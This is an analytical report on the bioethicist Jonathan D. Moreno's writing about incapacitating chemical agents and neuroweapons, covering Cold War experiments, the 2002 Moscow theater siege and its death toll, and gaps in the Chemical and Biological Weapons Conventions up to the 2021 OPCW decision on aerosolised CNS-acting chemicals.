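# Jonathan D. Moreno on incapacitating agents, neuroweapons and arms-control treaties

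## Who Moreno is, and what incapacitating agents are

Jonathan D. Moreno (born 1952) is an American philosopher and historian of bioethics, now emeritus at the University of Pennsylvania. Since the early 2000s he has written, alone and with co-authors, about what armies and intelligence agencies might do with brain science. Part of that work concerns incapacitating agents, chemicals meant to disable people temporarily without killing them, usually by acting on the brain. The US Army became interested in them around 1950, and they still appeal to soldiers and police who face gunmen among civilians. His main questions about these agents are whether any chemical can disable people safely and whether the treaties on chemical and biological weapons allow governments to try.

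### From secret experiments to *Mind Wars*

Jonathan Moreno's father, the psychiatrist Jacob Levy Moreno, ran a sanitarium. When Jonathan was ten, two dozen people came there to take LSD under his father's observation, according to *National Security, Neuroscience and Bioethics* (Burke 2006), an interview with Jonathan. He earned a doctorate in philosophy in 1977. In 1994 he joined the senior staff of President Clinton's commission on Cold War radiation experiments on people who did not know they were subjects. That work led to *Undue Risk: Secret State Experiments on Humans* (1999), his history of atomic, biological and chemical warfare research on human beings.

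The book brought him phone calls from strangers. In *DARPA on Your Mind* (Moreno, 2004), an essay for the Dana Foundation's magazine *Cerebrum*, he describes a call from a woman who believed the government had experimented on her, and says there are thousands like her. He thinks they are misguided, but that their fears hold an "irreducible kernel of truth", because scientists funded by the security agencies did look for ways to control minds.

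He knows those agencies from fairly close up. He once held top secret clearances, has worked for three presidential commissions, and served on Barack Obama's transition team in 2008–09. According to the biography on the Center for American Progress's page for his *Mind Wars*, he also sat on a committee of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that studied potentially disruptive technologies. Though a critic, he wants universities and the military to keep working together, and he told Burke that he favored more money for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most speculative science.

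Moreno published *Mind Wars* in 2006 and a revised edition in 2012, which added material on deep brain stimulation, neurohormones and interrogation. Only part of the book is about incapacitating agents. The Royal Society (2012), Britain's national academy of science, sorts the military uses of neuroscience by two goals: improving the performance of one's own forces and degrading the enemy's. Moreno covers both, and much of the book is about soldiers who need less sleep or steer machines by thought. In the excerpt printed by his publisher, he lists sixteen kinds of research that DARPA invited in early 2006, including research on the effects of nonlethal weapons on people.

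Between the two editions he took part in a 2008 study for the National Research Council (NRC), the body through which the US National Academies advise the government. In *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, Tennison and Moreno (2012) note that the Defense Intelligence Agency commissioned the study. According to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, the committee judged that neuroscience was not yet mature enough for operational use in war and intelligence, but a follow-up report in 2014 found that several branches of the field now were. The 2008 report also named oxytocin as a substance of interest without saying why. Oxytocin is a bioregulator, a substance the body makes to control its own functions, and researchers have linked it to trust. Tennison and Moreno suspected that the interest was in using it for interrogation.

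### The kinds of agent

Tear gas, a riot-control agent, irritates the eyes, nose and skin. People want to get away from it, and the effects pass soon after they do. An incapacitating agent, in the sense used here, usually acts on the brain. A person who has breathed or swallowed one may be unable to leave, and the effects can last long after the exposure ends.

A calmative is an incapacitating agent that sedates people or makes them compliant. Democracy Now! noted in 2002 that the military uses the word for what the press was calling mind-altering drugs. Not every incapacitating agent is a calmative. LSD, for example, disables people by disorienting them, and some of them become agitated. Usage varies between authors. In *The meaning of Moscow*, the lawyer Fidler (2005) groups tear gas with foul-smelling chemicals and sticky foam, and puts "calmatives, convulsants, incapacitants" in a separate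 class, listing calmatives as if they were distinct from incapacitants.

The distinction between tear gas and calmatives matters because the law treats riot control more leniently than chemical weapons. Moreno does not always keep the two separate. He and Nicholas Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, wrote *When neuroscience leads to neuroweapons* (2016) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. One paragraph in it moves from calmatives to a US military document about riot-control agents, then to an incapacitating gas. A reader could easily conclude that the same rules cover all three.

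"Nonlethal weapon" is a wider term that covers rubber bullets and stun guns as well as chemicals. The Pentagon's 1996 definition, which Fidler quotes, includes weapons "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate while minimizing deaths and permanent injury. NATO's definition refers to a low probability of fatality. Both depend on the designer's intent, so a weapon can meet them and still kill people. Skeptics objected to the name for this reason when the legal debate began in the late 1990s. They thought it made a weapon seem morally better because of its technology, before anyone had asked how, where and on whom soldiers would use it.

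"Neuroweapon" is the least settled of these terms. Evans and Moreno use it to mean a chemical, biological or toxin weapon that targets the brain and central nervous system. *A Brief Primer on the Concept of the Neuroweapon*, written by Washington, Dinh and colleagues for US military medical staff, also discusses directed energy and the microwaves that the Soviet Union aimed at the American embassy in Moscow. Moreno looked at such devices in 2004, under the older name of "psychotronic" weapons, and reported that experts disputed whether they existed. This report uses Evans and Moreno's narrower definition.

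### Why an anesthetic can be a weapon

Incapacitating agents are attractive because a drug that makes a surgical patient unconscious would do the same to a gunman. For the same reason, Evans and Moreno call research on these drugs dual use, meaning that it can be used for both medicine and weapons. Their example is drugs that act on the brain's alpha-2 adrenergic receptors. The US Army explored them as incapacitating agents in the 1980s, and doctors prescribe them in lower doses for Tourette's syndrome.

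Opioids such as fentanyl relieve pain and can cause unconsciousness, but they also slow breathing. They are safe in an operating room mostly because an anesthetist chooses a dose for one patient based on age, weight and health, watches that patient breathe, and has oxygen and an antidote within reach. A soldier who releases the same drug into a crowd cannot adjust the dose for each person, and the crowd may include children and people with lung disease.

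An arms-control inspector who finds a stock of anesthetic therefore learns very little about what its owner plans to do with it. The factory is no more informative, since, as Evans and Moreno point out, the same plants may make both lethal and nonlethal agents if the two differ only in dose.

### Army and CIA experiments, 1949–1969

The American search began at Edgewood Arsenal, the Army's chemical weapons center in Maryland. In 1949 its scientific director, L. Wilson Greene, wrote a classified report called "Psychochemical Warfare: A New Concept of War". He wanted compounds that would reproduce the mental side effects of nerve gas without the deaths, according to a *New Yorker* passage reprinted on the blog Isegoria. The passage describes a man who was given a tiny drop of nerve gas in a test. He could make little sense of the radio and did not know what to do with his knife and fork. He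 then felt tension so painful that it was as if someone were crushing his nerves in a vise.

The central figure in the article *Operation Delirium* (Khatchadourian, 2012) is James Ketchum, an Army doctor who hoped for war without killing. Ketchum joined the Army in 1956, became the military's leading expert on drugs that would temporarily disable an enemy's mind, and left in 1976. His motive matters because the humane argument for calmatives is as old as the program itself.

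Moreno tells the story mainly as one about consent. American officials suspected that North Korea and China had used hallucinogens to brainwash prisoners during the Korean War, and in the 1950s the CIA and the Army set out to learn what such drugs could do. Under the code name MKULTRA, the CIA gave LSD to people without telling them. One of them was Frank Olson, an Army anthrax expert, who fell to his death from a New York hotel in 1953. Moreno reports, but does not endorse, some people's belief that the drugging was part of an assassination.

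Harold Blauer, a tennis professional, died the same year. He had entered the New York State Psychiatric Institute with depression, and the institute had a secret contract with the Army Chemical Corps. Researchers there killed him with an overdose of mescaline, a hallucinogen, in an experiment he had not agreed to. (Moreno's essay spells his name "Blaur".) Moreno objects to the lack of consent. The case also bears on safety, though Moreno does not discuss this in the essay. The people giving the drug got the dose wrong even with a single patient in a hospital.

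Rules against such experiments already existed. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote at the trial of Nazi doctors after the Second World War, opens by making the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Less than two months after Blauer's death, the secretary of defense issued a top secret memorandum adopting the code as Pentagon policy for atomic, biological and chemical warfare experiments. Even so, in the 1960s the Army gave LSD to thousands of soldiers whose consent Moreno calls questionable. Many seem to have known that they would be given a hallucinogen, but not where or how.

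In 1969 President Nixon renounced the first use of chemical weapons and every method of biological warfare. Evans and Moreno attribute this partly to military disappointment. They argue that commanders had often overestimated what chemical weapons could do and underestimated the confusion these weapons cause on a battlefield, and that the arms races that followed were expensive and prone to error.

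Two treaties followed. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons, however they are made, but has no inspection system. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons, including those that disable people only temporarily, and provides for inspections. It also lets governments use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control.

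### Calmatives return, 1993–2003

Somalia revived the Pentagon's interest in non-lethal weapons. In Mogadishu in 1993, snipers fired on American troops from among civilians, and the troops could either take the losses or shoot back and kill bystanders. Marines brought pepper spray and a dazzling laser when they returned in 1995 to help evacuate a UN mission, according to Government Executive's *Non-lethal weapons raise political, ethical questions* (2002), and intensive research followed.

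Some of it concerned drugs. In 2000 three researchers at Pennsylvania State University's Applied Research Laboratory completed a 49-page study, *The Advantages and Limitations of Calmatives for Use as a Non-Lethal Technique*. In a widely quoted sentence, they called developing and using calmatives "achievable and desirable". The public learned of the study in the summer of 2002, when the Sunshine Project, a small Texas nonprofit, obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. CounterPunch's *Bombing the Mind* (2002) compared its contents to a Stanislaw Lem novel in which the authorities subdue protesters with drugs called "benignimizers".

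The support for that sentence is limited. The researchers had extensively reviewed the medical literature and new drug-industry products for the Pentagon's nonlethal weapons directorate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US moves into emerging bioweapon era*. That literature is about patients under medical care, so it can show that a drug sedates people but is much less useful for predicting what happens when a whole room of people inhales it. Fidler found the same gap across the field, where data on how most nonlethal weapons affect people were missing, thin or unhelpful to the claim that they do not kill.

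In October 2002, a few months after the study became public, Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-based gas into a Moscow theater to end a siege. More than a hundred hostages died of its effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Uses Opiate-Based Gas on Militants* (2002), which drew on press accounts. Even after this, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, asked in *Calming Down* whether calmatives might be a workable option for the police.

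The NRC's report on nonlethal weapons, *An Assessment of Non-Lethal Weapons Science and Technology*, appeared in 2003. Evans and Moreno quote its reference to "the theoretical possibility of peacefully incapacitating combatants/agitators" as evidence that the idea still had official support. The committee was more careful than the quotation suggests. It said two big research problems remained: measuring how well calmatives work and how wide their margin of safety is, and getting the right dose to people quickly. It warned that altering someone's mood without dangerously slowing their breathing takes tight control of the dose. Evans and Moreno, writing thirteen years later, treat this main technical difficulty as a reason to stop, whereas the NRC treated it as an engineering problem.

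### Moreno's writings on the subject

In *Mind Wars*, Moreno calls nonlethal weapons "in theory, morally superior" to more violent measures, but warns that they are hard to control in the field and might conflict with arms-control treaties. He suggests that research on calmatives could help people settle conflicts peacefully, or do the opposite if misapplied. As late as 2012, he listed calming a hostage situation among the possible uses of such drugs. He rejects incapacitating agents outright in his 2016 article with Evans, so he probably came to this position over time.

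- 2004: "Medical ethics and non-lethal weapons", *American Journal of Bioethics*. Moreno observes that these weapons seem to advance one of Augustine's requirements for a just war, that soldiers use no more force than the task needs. Fidler cites the piece for this point.
- Fall 2004: "DARPA on Your Mind", *Cerebrum*. This is his short history of military mind research, with a call for public debate about it.
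- 2006: *Mind Wars: Brain Research and National Defense*. The University of Pennsylvania's summary of Moreno (2006), in *Mind Wars*, already uses the word "neuroweapons", there for molecules that a virus would carry into the brain.
- About 2011: an article in *Slate*, ten years after the September 11 attacks. Moreno, in *Can Brain Research Keep Us Safe?*, suggests that the signature technology of the war on terrorism may turn out to involve the brain, and calls chemical arms control remarkably successful.
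- 2012: *Mind Wars: Brain Science and the Military in the 21st Century*, the revised edition.
- March 2012: "Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security", *PLoS Biology*, with Michael Tennison. They deal mostly with enhancement and lie detection, and bring in the CWC where they discuss drugs for interrogation.
- November 2012: an article in *The Scientist*. Moreno (2012), in *Military Mind Wars*, includes the remark about hostage situations.
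- November 2013: an article on neuroscience and national security for *Jane's Intelligence Review*, a journal that intelligence analysts read. The invitation reached him in Geneva in September, the week that American and Russian diplomats met there over Syria's chemical weapons. Moreno, in *Jane's Brain*, thought the editors had seen the connection.
- October 2016: "When neuroscience leads to neuroweapons", *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with Nicholas Evans. It is his fullest statement against nonlethal neuroweapons, though it misdates the Moscow siege to 2004.
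- Undated, but later than the siege: an article for the Center for American Progress. Moreno, in *Using Neuropharmacology to Improve Interrogation Techniques*, finds calmatives attractive in theory for soldiers and police alike, and objects that drugs like fentanyl act too slowly to be relied on against hostage-takers bent on suicide.

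## The Moscow theater siege and the case against a nonlethal neuroweapon

On the evening of October 23, 2002, armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theater in Moscow during a performance of the musical *Nord-Ost*. They demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya and threatened to kill the hostages and themselves if it refused. They had automatic weapons and grenades, and the women among them wore explosives, according to the microbiologist Mark Wheelis (2003) in *"Nonlethal" Chemical Weapons*. On the morning of October 26, Russian special forces released an incapacitating gas into the building, stormed it and killed all the captors. Hundreds of hostages survived, but many died in the theater or later in the hospital.

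Accounts differ on how many hostages there were and how many died. Early press reports gave more than 700 hostages and 115 to 117 dead, as the Arms Control Association noted that November. The Royal Society's *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012) gives about 800 and 129. The Moscow Times (2011) reported 130 dead, ten of them children. *Fentanyl and its derivatives* (Patocka, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the highest number of hostages, 979, and attributes 125 of 130 deaths to the gas. The gas therefore killed 13 percent of the hostages on those figures, compared with 17 percent on Wheelis's figures of about 125 out of 750. Most other accounts give 15 or 16 percent, or roughly one hostage in six.

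Fidler points out that this is more than twice the death rate of the "lethal" gases of the First World War, which Wheelis puts at about 7 percent of casualties. The comparison is rough because armies in that war had defenses against gas and the theater audience had none.

Russian officials first blamed the deaths on the conditions of captivity, according to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* (Valenzuela-Tapia, Quintul and colleagues, 2025). On October 30, four days after the raid, the health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said the gas was based on fentanyl and denied that it fell under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nine years later the government had still not named the exact compound.

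Outsiders had to work out what the gas contained. Wax, Becker and Curry (2003), in *Unexpected "gas" casualties in Moscow*, inferred from the available evidence that the Russians had combined a potent fentanyl derivative with an inhaled anesthetic. According to a 2025 review, *The risk of developing more potent fentanyl analogs*, a British laboratory later tested clothing from two survivors and urine from a third, and found carfentanil, which vets use to immobilize large animals, and remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. Samples from three people cannot show how much everyone else in the building inhaled.

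### How far poor medical care explains the deaths

Doctors can save many people who overdose on an opioid if they keep the airway open and give an antidote quickly. In Moscow they were slow to do either. Wheelis writes that evacuating and treating the hostages took hours. The special forces would not name the drug, and the Royal Society concluded that this kept emergency staff from responding effectively. *Fentanyls continue to replace heroin in the drug arena*, a 2017 review, reports that hospital doctors spent several hours trying one antidote after another.

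Survivors and relatives of the dead took Russia to court. They alleged that rescuers had piled unconscious people on the ground outside, and that some, laid on their backs, choked on their vomit or tongues, according to the case summary in E-Law Resources' *Finogenov v Russia*. The Royal Society's experts also thought that many victims had suffocated because of the position they collapsed in. In *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life by planning and conducting the rescue badly. Russian services had not shared information properly, and the evacuation had started late.

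Better care would probably have saved many of the dead, but none of these accounts estimates how many, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The drugs had begun slowing people's breathing before the rescuers got in. The hostages were also weak after three days of captivity, and the National Institute of Justice lists that weakness among the reported causes of death.

It would also be a mistake to treat the medical failure as separate from the weapon. A force that gasses 800 people creates 800 patients who may stop breathing at about the same time, in a building that may still contain live bombs. Commanders want surprise, and every ambulance crew they brief beforehand is a possible leak. (Nothing prevented the Russians from naming the drug once the raid had begun.)

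One siege is weak evidence of how deadly these drugs would be in other rescues, because outsiders don't know the dose, there is no comparison group, and a better-run rescue with the same drugs might have killed far fewer people. Unconfirmed reports collected by the Royal Society describe a possible second case in Nalchik in 2005, in which Russian forces used a narcotic agent against hostage-takers in a shop and then gave the victims an antidote. The reports identify neither the agent nor the antidote, so they don't help much in judging whether the Russians had learned to use such drugs safely. But the Moscow siege does refute the idea that hostages will reliably wake up because the drug came from medicine. About one hostage in six died, even though the government had three days to prepare and chose when to act.

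### Moreno's reading of the siege

In 2004, Moreno wrote that nonlethal weapons "seem to advance" a just-war requirement. The remark was tentative and covered a broad class of weapons, but it was still a more favorable starting point than one might expect from someone writing so soon after the siege.

In an undated article for the Center for American Progress that deals directly with the siege, Moreno worries mainly about how slowly the agent acted. He finds it puzzling that the captors did not react when they noticed that something was happening in the building, and suggests that they may have been too exhausted. Future hostage-takers might be more alert, and some of these captors apparently were, since Patocka and colleagues report that several had masks and fired back. Moreno adds that in the open air the agent would disperse too much to work. He concludes that governments "will need to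 develop a faster acting agent" before calmatives become an attractive option for such situations.

A weapons chemist could treat that as a research goal. For any given drug, a faster effect usually requires a larger dose, so without a better drug the proposed remedy would kill more hostages.

In March 2012 Tennison and Moreno added the legal objection that drugging a suspect to break down psychological defenses in interrogation may conflict with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They did not discuss Moscow. Moreno's remark that November about calming a hostage situation suggests he had not yet given up on such drugs.

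The 2016 article with Nicholas Evans is much more negative, though Evans and Moreno still concede that there is "in principle, a case" for these weapons when gunmen hold hostages, hide behind civilians or occupy a hospital. Moreno's ethics had therefore not changed much. In 2016, as in 2004, he thought that a weapon that truly only put people to sleep would be good to have. But he had changed his mind about whether anyone could make one. He had earlier thought that the available drugs were too slow, and now he thought that the ideal weapon was impossible. His advice to governments changed a lot too, from suggesting what they would need to develop to warning them against trying.

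Moreno does not explain his change of position, and it is unclear how much of it came from Evans. The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal Society had both published skeptical assessments by then, but Evans and Moreno mention neither. Their treatment of the Moscow siege is oddly thin. They get the year wrong and leave out the deaths, which are their best evidence.

### The flying pig

Evans and Moreno begin with the weapon its supporters imagine, a gas that puts everyone in a building to sleep so that the authorities can arrest the guilty. They compare it to a flying pig in a thought experiment, an image they borrow from the philosopher Michael Davis. A philosopher can reason correctly from the premise that a pig flies, but the conclusion will not tell a farmer what to do. Likewise, a perfectly safe gas may be better than bullets, but that has no bearing on whether an army should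 adopt the gases that exist.

The comparison is a little unfair, because pigs cannot fly at all, whereas a drug can be more or less safe. A police force only needs a gas that kills fewer people than its other options would. So the argument depends on how far real agents are from being safe, and Evans and Moreno give four reasons to think they are very far from it.

They start with dose. Nobody can fit it to each person in a crowd, some of whom may be allergic, and nobody knows enough about how gases spread in combat to be sure that a weapon will not kill. The pharmacology bears this out. For any drug, one curve shows how the wanted effect grows with the dose, and another does the same for the harmful effect. Pharmacologists usually measure the gap between them at the midpoints:

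therapeutic index = dose for half the harmful effect ÷ dose for half the wanted effect

A rescue force has to knock out nearly everyone, not just half the people in the building, because one conscious gunman is enough to set off a bomb. At the dose this requires, the frailest hostages may already be dying. The published therapeutic index can also mislead, because researchers measure it in animals or in people under medical care. Of the drugs for which the Royal Society gives a figure, remifentanil has by far the widest margin, and it was one of the two opioids the British laboratory found on the Moscow survivors.

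Military researchers ran into the same difficulty decades earlier. During the Cold War, Western weapons laboratories accepted a death rate of at most 2 percent, but their agents could seldom disable people effectively without exceeding it. Among 800 hostages, 2 percent would be 16 deaths. By 2003, according to Wheelis, the American program was aiming for less than 0.5 percent, or fewer than four deaths. Wheelis thought 10 to 20 percent was realistic even on optimistic assumptions. The death rate in Moscow falls within that range, but he published the estimate after the siege, so the match is weaker evidence than if he had predicted it beforehand.

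At a European symposium on nonlethal weapons in 2005, a group of Russian researchers who favored using such agents presented a paper on modeling the use of calmatives against hostage-takers in a building. Even they acknowledged that a dose strong enough to stop the captors would also seriously poison and kill some hostages. They considered this acceptable if there was no other option, and asked for more research.

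The BMA and the Royal Society reached similar conclusions about safety. According to *use of drugs as weapons* (2007), a post on a bioethics blog, the BMA concluded in its 2007 report on drugs as weapons that no agent could incapacitate people in a tactical situation without risk of death, and that one was unlikely to exist in the foreseeable future. The Royal Society wrote in its summary that an "absolutely safe" combination of agent and delivery system was not technically feasible, which is a weak claim because no weapon is absolutely safe. In the body of the report, it considered the more useful question of whether anyone could make a weapon with a low risk of death, and called the prospect "questionable". It allowed that chemists might one day design sedatives that do not suppress breathing. Such drugs would remove one cause of death, but unconscious people could still choke, and nobody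 could control how much each person inhaled.

Valenzuela-Tapia and colleagues add less on this point than the date of their paper might suggest, because they review existing literature and worry mostly about criminals and armies turning new recreational drugs into weapons. They cite Moscow as a case where a supposed incapacitating agent killed people, and they report no safer agent.

In April 2007, a month before the BMA's report appeared, a panel convened by the National Institute of Justice agreed that more research on calmatives for the police was reasonable. The panel advised against using them on peaceful protesters but could imagine using them in hostage rescues if medics stood by with an antidote. A researcher told the panel that carfentanil deserved further study. The panel did not decide whether a safe calmative was possible, so its view does not contradict the BMA's on the science.

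Evans and Moreno next argue that a drug's danger depends on the surroundings. A drug that only makes people unconscious can kill them if they pass out in the wrong place or position, just as a gentle shove can kill someone at the edge of a cliff. The Moscow siege supports this argument better than any of their others, because an airway can close in an ordinary theater seat. Some of these dangers are manageable, since rescuers can learn to put people on their sides and planners can have enough ambulances waiting. Soldiers in a city under fire would have a much harder time doing that than police who had surrounded a single building.

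Their complaint that commanders overrate chemical weapons has some historical support. The United States stockpiled an incapacitating agent called BZ and later judged it ineffective, partly because of its practical limitations. Moscow is a bad example for them, though, because the commanders got what they wanted. The captors did not blow up the theater, and the troops killed all of them. Wheelis has a better version of the argument, which is that the gas might not work a second time. He grants that the rescue might count as a success, since more than 80 percent of the hostages survived, but he expects the next hostage-takers to bring gas masks and perhaps an antidote. If even a few of them wore masks, the plan could fail while the hostages still breathed the full dose.

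Finally, Evans and Moreno doubt that armies would show the restraint that nonlethal weapons require. Police often kill people with weapons of this kind, even though the rules on lethal force are stricter for police than for soldiers. They argue that armies might use the same weapons in ways that kill more people. In Moscow, according to Wheelis, the troops shot the unconscious captors at point-blank range. The law of war forbids attacking people who can no longer fight, and Fidler reports that the shootings deepened humanitarian lawyers' fears that these weapons would encourage soldiers to break that rule. The troops may have feared that a captor wearing explosives would wake up, but no captor survived, even though the usual reason for wanting a nonlethal weapon is to spare lives.

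Vietnam is stronger evidence on this point because it was a war and involved thousands of tons of tear gas. American officials justified the gas as a way to save civilians mixed in with enemy fighters. Wheelis writes that troops occasionally used it for that, but mostly to drive the enemy out of cover and into gunfire and bombing. The Royal Society also worries that soldiers who would otherwise have held their fire might use a "nonlethal" agent where no force was justified.

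### The case for the gas

None of the four arguments deals with what might have happened to the hostages without the gas. The captors had explosives and had threatened to use them. According to the summary in the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was a real and immediate risk of mass deaths and that Russia had reason to think an assault was the "lesser evil". The judges found no violation in the decision to use the gas, because it made an explosion less likely and a rescue more feasible, but they condemned the planning and the medical response.

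Simple arithmetic shows why that position is reasonable. Suppose the captors would either have blown up the theater with everyone in it or have let everyone go. If the gas kills 16 percent of the hostages, using it saves lives on average whenever the chance of an explosion is above 16 percent. The captors were armed and said they were ready to die, so many officials would have put the chance higher. But the calculation leaves out other options, such as negotiating, which Wheelis writes that the government refused to do. If talks had a decent chance of freeing people, the gas would also have had to save more lives on average than talks.

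The ruling does not support the idea of a nonlethal weapon. In a 2010 note on the case, the court had already described the substance as "potentially lethal gas". Its judges later approved the use of the gas as a dangerous measure against a greater danger, and the same reasoning could justify sending in snipers.

The philosopher Fritz Allhoff argues more broadly in *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons* (2016) that international law sometimes allows soldiers to kill an enemy but not to disable him. They may shoot him, for example, but may not use tear gas on him as a method of warfare. Allhoff also mentions Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that causes high fever and exhaustion but kills fewer than 1 percent of those infected. The United States and the Soviet Union both made weapons from it. The Biological Weapons Convention now bans such weapons, even though armies may still bomb the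 enemy. Allhoff is unconvinced by the objection that nonlethal weapons would make it too easy to go to war, because states have always been willing enough to kill. He doubts that restricting these weapons reduces death and injury.

Moreno asks whether the use of gas in Moscow was flawed in principle or only in how it was carried out. He writes that if the Russians failed to foresee that the gas would be thicker in some parts of the hall than in others, that was a foolish mistake that need not happen again. This is too optimistic, since the Royal Society found that newer ways of delivering drugs had not solved the problem of controlling the dose.

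The paradox also depends on the forbidden weapon disabling people and the permitted one killing them. The Moscow gas both disabled and killed. Wheelis estimates that military firearms kill about 35 percent of the people they wound, a larger share than the gas killed of the people it affected. But a soldier can aim a rifle at a gunman, while the gas reached everyone in the theater, including the children. Allhoff's contrast between killing and disabling therefore mostly disappears for opioids. It is harder to dismiss for tear gas, which kills so rarely that its death rate cannot explain why soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare even where they may shoot.

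## Where the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions fall short

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the use of tear gas as a method of warfare. The treaty is stricter about most other toxic chemicals, but it makes an exception for law enforcement, which Evans and Moreno argue undercuts the prohibition. They also criticize the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) for having no inspectors. Elsewhere, Moreno and his co-authors worry about drugs used in interrogation and about devices that act on the brain. Some of these criticisms fit the treaty texts better than others.

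### What the treaties forbid

The CWC classifies chemicals mainly by their intended use. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm". This includes sarin, but also anesthetics, sleeping pills and tear gas. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include medicine, farming, research and protection against chemical attack. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as fueling rockets. The last permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control".

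The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a hospital to use fentanyl but prohibits putting the same drug in an artillery shell. Its lists of chemicals mostly determine what members must declare and what inspectors check, and a chemical that is on none of them can still be a weapon.

The treaty separately defines riot-control agents as unlisted chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling physical effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use them, but soldiers may not use them as a "method of warfare", a phrase the treaty does not define. Evans and Moreno cite an American military document that exploits this gap. It accepts the ban but argues that troops may still use riot-control agents defensively, for instance to disperse civilians an enemy is using as shields, or to rescue people.

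Article I of the BWC forbids members to make or keep germs, other biological agents or toxins unless the type and amount are justified for medicine, protection or another peaceful use. It covers toxins from any source, including those a chemist builds from scratch. It also forbids members to have weapons designed to deliver these agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The treaty has no clause about law enforcement.

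Crowley and Dando (2023), in *Lost in the Gap*, write that the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions are both meant to cover toxins, bioregulators and synthetic versions of them.

### A sedative gas used by police and by soldiers

Suppose police pump a synthetic sedative into a building to free hostages. The sedative is a toxic chemical under the CWC because it can incapacitate people, but the treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement if their type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Governments disagree about whether this use would qualify.

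If soldiers use the same sedative against insurgents in a town, the sedative is a chemical weapon and its use is illegal, because fighting a war is not a permitted purpose. This is true even if the soldiers want to spare civilians or everyone wakes up unharmed.

The hard cases fall between warfare and law enforcement. The CWC's law-enforcement exemption depends on what people are doing, not on whether they are soldiers or police, and the treaty does not define law enforcement. A government that regards insurgents as criminals could therefore describe an assault on a hospital they have occupied as a police operation. Most of Evans and Moreno's "unconventional" scenarios are like this.

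The BWC probably does not apply to either operation if the sedative is a synthetic drug like fentanyl, which no organism makes. Evans and Moreno's claim that nonlethal neuroweapons run contrary to both treaties is therefore doubtful for the best-known example, the Moscow gas. But soldiers who used a bioregulator, such as a copy of one of the body's own opioids, as a weapon would violate both treaties.

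The BWC looks stricter than the CWC on policing because it has no law-enforcement exemption, though a government could argue that policing is a peaceful purpose. Police use of pepper spray gives that argument some support. Crowley and Dando think that using the spray's plant-derived active ingredients in armed conflict would breach the BWC, yet police in many countries carry it and hardly anyone accuses them of having biological weapons.

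The Moscow operation was close to the police case. Russia's health minister denied that the gas fell under the CWC, but a fentanyl derivative that can knock people out is plainly a toxic chemical. Russia could more plausibly have argued that ending a siege in its own capital was law enforcement. Even then, it would have had to explain how using a gas that killed more than 120 hostages was consistent with rescuing them. According to Crowley and Dando, Russia's position is that the CWC does not regulate the use of such weapons in law enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with Article II, whose condition about types and quantities applies to every permitted purpose. The European Court of Human Rights judged the raid under the right to life and did not settle the question about the CWC.

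### The law-enforcement exemption and the 2021 decision

The law-enforcement exemption can be read narrowly, as allowing police to use only riot-control agents as chemical weapons, or broadly, as also allowing other toxic chemicals if the type and amount suit the task. The wording favors the broad reading, because "law enforcement including domestic riot control" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. Lethal injection is also hard to reconcile with the narrow reading, because prisons carry it out with chemicals that are not riot-control agents.

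But under the broad reading, a government could legally develop a sedative weapon, stockpile it and train people to use it, as long as it said the weapon was for the police. If a war came, the army would have access to it. Evans and Moreno were right to see this as a serious weakness.

In 2018 the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC, concluded that chemicals acting on the central nervous system do not meet the definition of riot-control agents, and warned that they can have "a very low safety margin" as aerosols. This undermined part of the case for such weapons. The board's reasons for the warning were much the same as those Evans and Moreno had given two years earlier.

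The CWC's members took up this advice on December 1, 2021. In the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), they decided that using these chemicals as aerosols "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". They added that munitions and devices specifically designed to harm people by releasing these aerosols are chemical weapons. Australia, Switzerland and the United States started the initiative, and 52 members sponsored it, according to OPCW (2021).

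The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. A decision of this kind needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, according to *OPCW*, Quinn's summary of the meeting for a coalition of nongovernmental organizations. This one got 89 percent of the yes and no votes, but 85 is fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members. The *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists the opponents: Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. Syria joined China, Iran and Russia in a statement on the subject but did not vote, because the other members had suspended its voting rights that April. The abstainers included India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Several countries that abstained in votes at the meeting objected to making decisions without consensus.

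Russia had set out its objections in March, when the OPCW's Executive Council considered the text. Shulgin (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, called the proposal "a pig in a poke" because it did not list the chemicals it would ban. He later told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that there were about 10,000 such substances, many used in farming and medicine. He also argued that the ban would disrupt trade and might classify a hospital device for giving aerosolized painkillers as a chemical weapon.

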